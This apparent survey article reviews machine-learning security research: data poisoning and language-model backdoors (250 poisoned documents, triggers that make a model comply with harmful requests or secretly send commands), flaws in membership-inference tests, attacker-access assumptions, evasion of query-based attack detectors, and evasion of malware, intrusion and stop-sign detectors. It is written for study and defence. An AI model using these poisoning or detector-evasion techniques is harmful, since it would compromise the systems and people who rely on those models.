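Carlini and colleagues bought some expired domain names and recorded who requested the missing images. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they served no images. To measure the possible damage, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M without changing the captions. They used only addresses that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. In another test, the attack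 made a safety filter flag a chosen image as indecent more than 90% of the time.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because many training datasets use copies that Wikipedia makes of its site on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying follows a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. Editors usually undo vandalism on the live page within minutes, but the copy keeps the false text.

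Maintainers can publish a digital fingerprint of each image so that users can detect replacements. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted such checks, but strict checks also reject images with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues found about 183 million images in LAION-400M that no longer closely matched the originals. They looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-name attack and found none.

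### 250 documents

A fixed percentage is also an odd assumption for language models, because larger models train on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, poisoning 0.1% of the data would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). That study found that 250 documents were enough.

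The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on proportionally more ordinary text, but the number of poisoned documents was 100, 250 or 500 at every model size. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to produce a model that wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish.

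The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack still worked when their share was more than 20 times smaller.

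Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the number of ordinary examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

This pattern doesn't hold for every kind of poisoning. Convex Polytope became less successful as the number of poisons increased from 5 to 500, because the number of clean images increased too. Souly and colleagues also didn't test models close to the size of today's leading ones. Rando and colleagues point out that a single training run of such a model can cost millions of dollars, which rules out repeating it with and without poison.

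### What the gibberish trigger shows

Anthropic explains that gibberish was a convenient choice for the study because researchers can measure it without fine-tuning. The attack could do some harm, since someone could put the trigger on a web page to stop models from reading the page properly. The result shows that a few hundred documents can link a rare word to a drastic change in behaviour, but not that 250 documents could make a model leak private data or write insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also stresses this limit.

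More complex behaviour may need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a model with 4 billion parameters so that a trigger makes it secretly send commands to other software. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but it was several times higher than for gibberish. The two studies poisoned different stages of training, so the complexity of the behaviour may not explain the whole difference.

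It is also unclear how well a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later stages of training. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, although further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with planted comments that favoured one of two rival names. When the comments made up 0.1% of the tokens, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured name 18.6 percentage points more often. After fine-tuning, about 40% of this effect (7.4 points) remained. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

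This suggests that fine-tuning removes more of the poison from larger models, but a mild preference may fade more easily than a backdoor with a rare trigger. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, though those backdoors weren't planted during pretraining. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which sensitivity to poison changed during training, so a measurement at one checkpoint may not be representative.

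### Why average accuracy misleads in membership inference

The simplest membership inference attack labels an example as training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold, because loss tends to be lower on examples the model has trained on. People use such tests to look for private records, copyrighted books or leaked exam questions in a model's training data.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of privacy risk. Suppose two attacks are each tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Attack A identifies 10 members with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else, which gives it 50.25% accuracy. Attack B flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members, which gives it 60% accuracy. B scores higher even though its flags are only weak evidence of membership and A exposes 10 people with certainty.

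Researchers therefore often report the true-positive rate (the share of members flagged) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members flagged). If the attacks may flag only 0.1% of non-members, A still finds about 1.1% of members. B can meet that limit only by discarding most of its flags at random, so it finds 0.15%. A common alternative, the AUC, is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. It averages over all thresholds, so it can hide an attack like A, as accuracy does.

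False positives matter even more when members are rare. If 1% of the tested examples are members, only 1.5% of the examples B flags are members. Measuring a low false-positive rate also requires many non-members. With 500, a 1% rate means only five false positives.

### Telling old text from new

Even a good metric gives a misleading result if members and non-members differ in some way besides membership. Developers rarely publish the training data of large language models, so researchers have often had to guess which texts are members. WikiMIA, a popular test set, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events from 2023 onwards as non-members. An attack can do well on it just by telling old text from new.

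Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested this with "blind" methods that don't use the model. On WikiMIA, checking whether a text mentioned any date from 2023 or later found 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. The best published attack, which did use a model, had found 43.2%. A simple classifier based on which words appear in the text found 94.7%.

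The blind methods beat the best published result on all eight datasets in the study. The table gives five of them.

| Test set | Measure | Best attack using a model | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI image captions | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
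| Research papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers, February against March 2023 | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Narrowing the gap to one month didn't completely remove the problem. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which came out that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference with a deadline that month. Members and non-members can also differ because they come from different sources. The non-members in LAION-MI were captions translated into English, and certain characters, including some Russian letters, were much more common among the members.

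*SoK* (2024), a review of the field, also used a word-based classifier with no access to any model. It found strong differences between members and non-members in every test set that researchers built after a model's release. Such test sets therefore can't show whether the published attacks learn anything from the model.

### A worked example

Suppose a model finished training in 2020. A tester has 100 texts from 2016 that were in the model's training data, 100 from 2023 that weren't, and another 100 from 2016 that the developer happened to leave out. The loss attack flags a text as a member if the model's loss on it is below 3. The blind rule flags a text as a member if the text mentions no year after 2020.

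| Texts | Flagged by the loss attack | Flagged by the blind rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, members | 85 | 100 |
| 2023, non-members | 20 | 10 |
| 2016, non-members | 80 | 100 |

Against the texts from 2023, the loss attack correctly classifies 85 of 100 members and 80 of 100 non-members, an accuracy of 82.5%. The blind rule reaches 95%. Against non-members from 2016, the blind rule drops to 50%, as it should, and the loss attack drops to 52.5% because it wrongly flags 80 of the 100 non-members as members. Being in the training data therefore raised the number of flagged texts only from 80 to 85. The rest of the attack's apparent success came from the model having lower loss on 2016 topics than on 2023 ones.

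### Fairer tests and what they leave out

The best solution is to separate members from non-members at random. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with open models whose developers published the training data and checkpoints saved during training. At a given checkpoint, the members are texts the model has already seen, and the non-members are texts it will see later. Both come from the same distribution, so a blind method should do no better than guessing. The benchmark covers about six published attacks on models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

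*OLMo-Detect* (2026) extends testing to models with up to 32 billion parameters and to several stages of training. Its main test sets match members and non-members on date, text quality and vocabulary. A second version has the same non-members but unmatched members. Comparing an attack's scores on the two versions gives an idea of how much it relies on differences in these features. Matching is less reliable than a random split because the groups can look alike on average and still differ in unusual cases, as Das and colleagues found with LAION-MI.

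Poor attack results on a fair test don't prove that a model protects privacy. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations for such results. Models may retain little of any one text, because they usually see each text only once among a huge number of others. Texts inside and outside the training data may also share so much wording that the distinction between them blurs. Rando and colleagues give the example of a model that knows the plot of a Harry Potter book from reviews and Wikipedia without having trained on the book.

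Privacy can depend on what a model reveals rather than on membership. If someone's phone number appears on 50 web pages, they want to know whether the model will reveal the number, and it matters little to them whether it trained on a particular page.

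## What published attacks assume about the attacker's access

Tests of evasion attacks also depend on assumptions, mainly about the attacker's access. PGD needs the model's parameters, and Square Attack may need thousands of queries for one image. Most of the image tests described so far also let the attacker set the exact value of every pixel.

Generous assumptions about the attacker's access are useful for testing a defence, because a model that withstands an attacker who knows everything also withstands one who knows less. They are less useful for judging danger, because a white-box attack can reveal a weakness that an attacker who can't get the parameters may never find.

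### What outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about what outsiders could see or change in their systems. It compared their answers with what six kinds of attack require: evasion, poisoning, backdoors, membership inference, model stealing (copying a model's behaviour by collecting its outputs) and attribute inference (working out properties of the training data from the model's parameters).

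Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six attacks are relevant in practice, meaning that at least some participants gave outsiders the necessary access. Between 34% and 38% gave enough access for black-box evasion, model stealing and membership inference, which require little more than the ability to query the model. Only 4.1% did so for white-box evasion, 4.7% for backdoors, 4.8% for attribute inference and 6.6% for poisoning.

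Of the participants, 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and another 7.4% accepted inputs from outsiders but didn't show them the outputs. Attacks that learn from a model's outputs are useless against systems that hide them, because the attacker can't tell which attempts work.

Studies of poisoning often assumed far more access than participants reported. In 13 of 16 poisoning studies from an earlier review, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three more. At most 10.7% of participants took that share of their data from public sources, and 30.3% took none. An outsider could alter at most the public share, and one attacker is unlikely to control all of it. However, attacks that need only a few hundred documents don't depend on such broad access. A ready-made model can also contain a backdoor, and 48.1% of participants fine-tuned models from other developers.

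These percentages are rough. Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, Slack groups and personal contacts, mostly in Europe and North America. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could check the answers, and 70 people didn't finish it. Only 51.7% had models in production. The paper gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, but that applies only to a random sample. Some answers also seem inconsistent, since 48.1% said outsiders couldn't query their model but only 36.5% said the number of permitted queries was zero.

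Participants could report only the access they knew about. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers found the facial recognition company Clearview AI's source code and passwords on a badly configured server. An attacker could have used them to download information about the company's models. In another case, the email security company Proofpoint put its spam model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers sent many emails, collected the scores and trained their own copy of the model.

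### How many queries an attacker gets

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries participants allowed with the number that published attacks need.

| Queries | Participants who allow this many | Black-box evasion studies that need this many | Model-stealing studies that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
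| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

They point out that most of the studies fall in the middle rows, where few participants do. This comparison exaggerates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows unlimited queries. Adding up the rows gives a better idea of how much a large query count limits the attacker. An attack that needs only a handful of queries could run against up to 44.4% of participants' systems, and one that needs 1,000 could run against 24.1%.

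A system's owner can also watch for suspicious queries, because attacks usually send many slightly different versions of the same input and ordinary users rarely do. Eykholt and colleagues tested detectors that store the last 50 queries and raise an alarm when a new query closely resembles a stored one. They ran 100 attacks on each of two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. Without a detector, every attack eventually succeeded. With the Blacklight detector, Square Attack succeeded before an alarm in 24 trials on the normally trained network and 13 on the adversarially trained one.

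The attacks in this simulation may have been unrealistically strong. Square Attack succeeded in all 100 trials, yet in the paper's standard test it reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 82.60% to 81.32%. One possible reason is that the changes added up over repeated rounds and exceeded the stated budget.

Blacklight raised no false alarms on three test sets, the largest of which had 117,577 photographs of landmarks. But test sets may contain fewer near-duplicates than real traffic, where people resend the same photograph or upload several frames of one video.

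### Should a defence have to work alone?

Eykholt and colleagues use these results to argue that researchers have been too lenient with attacks and too strict with defences. Researchers often assume that an attacker can query a model undetected and without limit, then expect the model to withstand this with no help from the system around it. Eykholt and colleagues think this discourages work on defences that would slow attackers down without stopping all of them. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences among those accepted at two leading security conferences in 2023.

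The main example Eykholt and colleagues give is a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the detection model's parameters and at least 30% of the week's access log, or about 24,700 entries. A typical doctor sees 20 patients a day, which Eykholt and colleagues count as 140 entries in a seven-day week. The attacker could also observe colleagues, but would still have to learn thousands of entries without being noticed. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but could probably bypass the detector.

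The count of conference papers is weaker evidence, because it leaves out the defences that reviewers rejected and doesn't show whether those defences worked. Reviewers had good reason to be suspicious, because many published defences failed once someone adapted an attack to them.

The argument also seems to conflict with Kerckhoffs' principle that a defence should withstand attackers who know its design. Designs tend to leak, and replacing one is much harder than changing a password. Carlini and colleagues therefore see no justification for testing a defence only against attackers who don't know it exists.

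But knowing how a system works doesn't give an attacker unlimited attempts. A thief may know that a four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values and that a cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, but guessing at random still has only a 0.03% chance of success.

The query detector does worse by this standard. Eykholt and colleagues let the attacker send harmless images between the attack queries. With 35 rounds of harmless queries between attack rounds, Square Attack's successes rose only from 13 to 23 out of 100. With longer gaps, the attacks succeeded almost every time, presumably because the detector no longer stored the earlier queries. An attacker who knows the detector's memory length can therefore avoid it.

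The harmless queries still add to the attacker's total. Square Attack took about 15 rounds on the adversarially trained network, so sending 50 harmless queries between rounds would add about 700. That would rule out the attack on systems that allow fewer than 100 queries, but would hardly matter on those with no limit. A defence like this should therefore be judged by how many extra queries it forces an attacker who knows about it to make.

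### Attacks computed on another model

Query limits and detectors do little against transfer attacks, which craft adversarial examples on a substitute model and send only the finished examples to the target. Researchers often train the substitute and the target on the same data, which real attackers may not have.

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the attacker's model differs from the target's. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and class balance. Each can match or differ between the two models, which gives eight cases.

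In one study, researchers used photographs from Bing and Google for three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they trained 24 networks, covering two image sources, three architectures and four class balances. They computed seven attacks on each network and tried them on all 24 networks for the same task, which made 12,096 tests. Another 864 tests used simple edits such as blurring, for a total of 12,960.

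Architecture made the biggest difference. Across all tasks, attacks did better when the architectures matched and mostly failed when they didn't, even though Alecci and colleagues let most attacks change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. On photographs of men and women, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time in four of the eight cases.

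Simple edits did better than computed attacks in 79, 81 and 101 of the 336 comparisons on each of the three tasks, or 26% overall. Most of these cases occurred when the architectures differed. The most effective edit covered part of the picture with a black square, which may have worked simply by hiding information the network needed.

The class balance of the target's training data also mattered. When only 20% of those images showed men, the strongest attack could reliably make the network classify men as women, whatever the balance of the attacker's own data. Making it classify women as men was very difficult. This could help criminals, because malware and fraud are usually the rarer class in training data, but Alecci and colleagues tested only photographs.

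The study gives less information about the effect of using different data. Its statistical test compares attacks from Bing-trained networks on Google-trained ones with attacks in the other direction. The attacker's data source differs from the target's in both cases, so the test can't measure how much an attacker loses by not having the target's data.

Attacks can transfer much better on other tasks. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) attacked five detectors of fake faces with a budget of 9/255. PGD succeeded 99.6% of the time using the target's parameters, 89.8% using a different detector, and 66.7% when the test images also came from a different collection.

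All five detectors had the same training data and only the test images changed, so that last figure doesn't show how an attacker would do with different training data. The detectors were also less accurate on the new images without an attack, and the success rate counts every attacked image they got wrong. Some of the "successful" attacks may therefore have been ordinary mistakes.

Serrano and colleagues also found that how well a defence works can depend on the choice of images. Adversarial training with PGD examples from several detectors cut the average success rate of attacks from a different detector from 68.7% to 14.4%. On the new collection, the success rate fell only from 55.8% to 54.1%.

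### Does the change have to be small?

An attacker with access to a model may have no reason to keep changes to its input small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system where an attacker would need an invisible change, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but can crop the picture because viewers will tolerate it. A spammer can write a new message from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over without knowing any machine learning.

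Standard tests also give the attacker a random image to alter, while a real attacker can often choose what to send. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", which submits ordinary images and waits for a mistake. The two networks that Eykholt and colleagues trained were right on 93.07% and 82.60% of ordinary images. If an attacker tries ten random images, the chance of at least one mistake is

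$$1-0.9307^{10}\approx 51\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.8260^{10}\approx 85\%$$

The second network is the adversarially trained one, so the defence makes this attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues also tried visible changes on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its stated budget. Drawing a line across each digit in a random direction caused a mistake after a median of six queries. When they changed only the background, accuracy fell to zero, although people could still read the digits.

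Ian Goodfellow, a member of the team, disagreed with part of this argument. Goodfellow thought that the number of mistakes a model makes matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. Whether to accept more ordinary mistakes in return for robustness then depends on how often attackers turn up. If $C$ is accuracy without an attack and $R$ is accuracy under attack, the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall when the share of attacked inputs is above

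$$q=\frac{C_{\text{ordinary}}-C_{\text{robust}}}{(C_{\text{ordinary}}-C_{\text{robust}})+(R_{\text{robust}}-R_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

Eykholt and colleagues' two networks had 2.25% and 51.59% accuracy under PGD, so they would be equally accurate overall if the share of inputs attacked, $q$, were 10.47/(10.47 + 49.34), or 17.5%. Few systems are likely to face attacks on that many of their inputs. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, though, and a lower share would be enough to favor the more robust network if mistakes on attacked inputs did more harm.

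### The case for small changes

Goodfellow and colleagues originally meant small changes to be an easy-to-score toy problem, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues say this hasn't happened. Mangal, Leino and colleagues are more optimistic in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), citing work in which robustness to small changes also improved robustness to other kinds. The evidence is mixed, since Scionis and colleagues found that a network trained for one norm can do very badly under another.

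Mangal and colleagues also argue that methods for small changes can be adapted. Rotating a photograph may change its pixels greatly, but a tester can limit the angle instead and use similar mathematics. Defining "looks the same to a person" precisely enough for a proof is much harder. A second network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

The strongest argument for testing models against small changes, which Carlini and colleagues make, is that robustness to them is a minimum requirement, since an attacker who is free to make large changes can also make small ones. This assumes that the attacker controls the input exactly. Someone uploading an image file does, but someone altering a road sign can't choose every pixel the camera records. A model can therefore fail the standard test and still be safe from some physical attacks.

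*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) accepts small changes as a natural starting point but criticizes using one budget for every image and every direction of change. The same amount of change might be harmless when scattered over the sky but alter the meaning when it adds a stroke to a digit. The paper also notes that progress on RobustBench has levelled off and doubts that more data and larger models will be enough for perfect robustness.

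### Open weights and public interfaces

Grosse and colleagues ran their survey in the spring and summer of 2023 and left out people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT. Their figure of 4.1% for white-box evasion may therefore be much too low for companies that now build on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An attacker can query such a model privately and without limit, and the developer can't take back the copies. Someone who only wants harmful answers can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, so they don't need a jailbreak.

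If a company fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result secret, an attacker can still download the original and use it as the substitute. The original has the same architecture as the target and shares much of its training, which removes the mismatch that stopped most attacks in Alecci and colleagues' tests. Alecci and colleagues didn't test models with a shared origin, but their results suggest that attacks would transfer well between such models.

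Publishing a robust model can also help people attack other models. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), adversarial examples computed on adversarially trained networks lowered the accuracy of other networks more than examples computed on ordinary networks did. The experiments used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16 brightness steps, four times the usual budget for ImageNet.

Public chatbots give almost anyone black-box access to a leading model, and users can type whatever they like. But the provider can record every query, close accounts and change its filters, whereas a downloaded model stays as vulnerable as it was at release unless its users update it. An attacker can avoid much of the provider's monitoring by preparing prompts on an open model first, although most such attempts failed on the target in Ehghaghi and colleagues' test.

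## From a fooled model to a compromised system

An attacker with plenty of access to a model can still fail to do any damage. Most published attacks change the numbers a model receives, but a real attacker has to produce a working file, network connection or road sign that results in those numbers. Even if the model then makes a mistake, other components of the system may check its answer, average it with earlier ones or overrule it.

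### Numbers that no real object could produce

Many security models classify a file or network connection using a list of measurements, called a feature vector, that software extracts from it. A feature-space attack changes the measurements, while a problem-space attack changes the object itself before the software measures it. An attack is realisable if its altered input can exist as a working object.

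For image files the difference hardly matters, because the features are pixel values and almost any combination of them is a valid image. In other fields the features depend on one another. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a detector for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Its features include the number of connections, the number of bytes and the bytes per connection.

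Suppose a hijacked computer makes 10 connections and sends 5,000 bytes, or 500 per connection. PGD treats these as three unrelated numbers and might change them to 9.8, 5,100 and 520. No traffic has these measurements, since a computer can't make 0.8 of a connection, and 9.8 × 520 is 5,096, not 5,100.

Attackers also have difficulty constructing an object that has the features they want. Padding one packet raises the maximum packet size, but it also raises the average and total sizes, and these side effects can push the model's answer either way. Attackers can't directly control other features, such as the size of the replies, which the target computer determines.

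Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, deal with this by searching only among edits that are safe to make. An ordinary attack adds a change δ to the input $x$. They replace $x+\delta$ with a function $h$ that edits the object, and δ now controls which edits it makes:

$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(h(x;\delta),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(\delta)\le\varepsilon$$

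The function $g$ measures the size of the edit, for example as the number of bytes inserted or changed. A single misplaced byte can stop a Windows program from running, so $h$ may only make changes that don't affect what the program does.

Demetrio and colleagues used this method on a sample of the Petya ransomware, targeting a popular decision-tree detector. They then uploaded the result to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many commercial products. The number of products that flagged the file fell from 59 to 40, although the attack wasn't aimed at any of them. This shows that realisable attacks on malware detectors exist and can transfer. But most of the products still caught the file, and a single sample can't give a success rate. The test also covered only file scans, while installed antivirus software can watch what a program does when it runs.

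### Training on unrealistic examples

Realistic attacks can be very slow. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed 45.3 seconds on average to produce one altered malware file, compared with 0.002 seconds for a PGD example. Adversarial training uses many examples, so it would help if the fast, unrealistic ones also protected models against realistic attacks.

They tested this on seven datasets across three tasks. For each dataset, they trained one model on unrealistic examples and another on the same number of realistic ones, then ran a realistic attack on both.

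- In text classification, the unrealistic attack changed letters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attack replaced words with near-synonyms, as in "faintly executed comedy". A proofreading program filtered out 87% of the successful letter changes but only 7% of the successful synonym attacks.
- In botnet detection, the unrealistic attack was PGD. The realistic one, FENCE, adjusts related features together so that they stay consistent.
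- In malware detection, PGD and two similar attacks changed the features, while the realistic attack, AIMED, edited the program file and ran it in isolation to check that it still worked.

The table gives robust accuracy against the realistic attack, with PGD as the unrealistic attack for malware.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
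| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, the unrealistic examples gave 12% to 31% of the improvement that the realistic ones gave. Against a different synonym attack that neither model had trained on, they gave 36% to 56%.

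The unrealistic examples were useless for malware. One feature-space attack raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points, or about six files in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The other two slightly lowered it, even though one of them was designed to follow known relationships between the features. Using 6,000 unrealistic examples instead of 1,500 didn't help.

The 100% botnet result comes from tests against FENCE alone. FENCE follows gradients, so this figure is an upper bound that a different attack might lower. FENCE also works in feature space, so its examples should correspond to possible traffic, but the experiment didn't generate any traffic to check.

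Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing where the two kinds of attack move an input. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between their directions was 0.88 to 0.97 for the botnets and only 0.39 for malware. PGD moved malware an average of 2% of the distance to the nearest example of the class it was imitating, while AIMED moved it 42 times that distance. PGD therefore stayed far from the inputs that real edits produce, and raising its budget above 0.1 didn't increase the largest distance it moved an example.

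The explanation works less well for text. Film reviews had about the same similarity in direction as the Neris botnet (0.89 against 0.88) and a closer match in distance. Yet the unrealistic examples gave full protection on Neris and less than a third of the possible improvement on film reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that the synonym attack reached a wider range of inputs than the letter changes.

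They advise developers to try unrealistic examples, but conclude that if a small number doesn't help, no number will. Three tasks are too few to support such a general rule.

### Is evading an intrusion detector impractical?

A network intrusion detector watches traffic and alerts staff to suspected attacks. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026, first version 2023), elShehaby and Matrawy argue that outsiders face too many obstacles to use most published attacks on these detectors.

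An outside attacker can't edit the feature vector, so they have to change the packets. To do that well, they need to know which features the detector uses. They can't learn this by querying the detector, because its alerts go only to the network's own staff. The altered packets also have to arrive intact and still do harm, and researchers rarely check that they do. Some studies avoid these problems by assuming that the attacker already controls the detector well enough to query it. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that someone with that much control could find a way through by trial and error.

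Three approaches need less access, but each has a drawback. An attacker can add random padding to packets, which requires no knowledge of the detector but sometimes makes the traffic easier to catch. The attacker could also infer what the detector is doing from signs such as response times, but these change with network load. The last approach is a transfer attack from a model trained on captured traffic, but the published version assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data.

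Detectors also change over time. elShehaby and Matrawy computed attacks on three detectors, then retrained the detectors daily on ordinary data and tried the old attacks again. The table gives their results for PGD.

| Detector | Measure | No attack | Same day | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Simple neural network | Malicious traffic caught | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
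| Convolutional network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Convolutional network | Malicious traffic caught | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Linear classifier | Accuracy | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Linear classifier | Malicious traffic caught | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining clearly weakened the attacks, but the simple neural network was less safe than its accuracy figures suggest. After two retrainings it still missed 14% of the malicious traffic, compared with none before the attack, and an intruder who can try repeatedly may need to get through only once.

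For the convolutional network, accuracy makes the same-day attack look much more damaging than it was. Only 8% of the malicious traffic got through. The attack also altered harmless traffic, and the published figures imply that about three-quarters of it set off an alarm, which lowered accuracy. An intruder usually can't alter other people's traffic and wants to avoid alarms.

The linear classifier's complete recovery is surprising, since each random retraining sample included data from earlier days, and attacks often transfer between similar models. It would be worth checking whether the attack failed for some reason other than the retraining.

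The experiment also gave the attacker full knowledge of the original model and direct control of the features, which elShehaby and Matrawy consider unrealistic. They chose this setup to see whether simple retraining could weaken a very strong attack. But they didn't test random padding, the attack they consider most practical, and they expect that retraining wouldn't affect it.

elShehaby and Matrawy returned to the subject in May 2026 with *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, which tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks and found that smaller ones were generally harder to attack. At the largest budget, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time on a network with one hidden layer and 30 features, but more than half the time on deeper, adversarially trained networks that used all 123.

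In that comparison, the attacker can change four times as many features on the deeper networks as on the small one, and no version of the small network is adversarially trained. elShehaby and Matrawy also attribute part of the small network's robustness to gradient masking, which has repeatedly made weak defences look strong. All three of their attacks rely on gradients. They argue again that such attacks are impractical here and random padding is more realistic, but masked gradients offer no protection against random padding.

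The two papers make a good case that the usual attacks in the literature need access that outsiders rarely have. They don't show that evading a detector is impractical in general, and elShehaby and Matrawy say that such attacks can do harm. Much of the papers' argument depends on the detector being secret, so it would be weaker for a model that anyone can download.

### Missing a stop sign without running it

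In a self-driving system, a detector looks for signs in each camera frame, a tracker combines the results over time, and other software plans the route and controls the brakes. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether published attacks on the detector make a car run a stop sign.

Researchers printed stop signs carrying the attack patterns and filmed them from 45 metres away down to 4 metres. They measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance, then used these rates in a simulator running a complete driving system. The attacks succeeded against the detectors alone between 5.2% and 71.2% of the time, about 45% on average, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

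Even the 71.2% comes mostly from the detector's own failures. YOLO v2 couldn't detect an unaltered stop sign more than 20 metres away, and these misses counted as attack successes. If we average its miss rates on the unaltered sign over the same distances, we get 66.4%, so the attack added only about 5 points.

The tracker explains much of the rest. With the settings of Baidu's Apollo driving system, the tracker starts following a sign after the detector has seen it in four consecutive frames, and drops it only after six consecutive misses. If the detector misses each frame independently with a probability of 60%, the chance that it misses six particular frames in a row is $0.6^6$, or 4.7%.

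The distance at which the detector misses the sign also matters. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so an attack that hides the sign only at closer range is too late to keep the car from stopping in time. One attack succeeded 53.1% of the time overall, but the detector still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances that affect braking. The table leaves out speeds at which the car ran the sign even without an attack.

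| Attack and detector | Detector success, original | Detector success, redesigned | Stop signs run, original | Stop signs run, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
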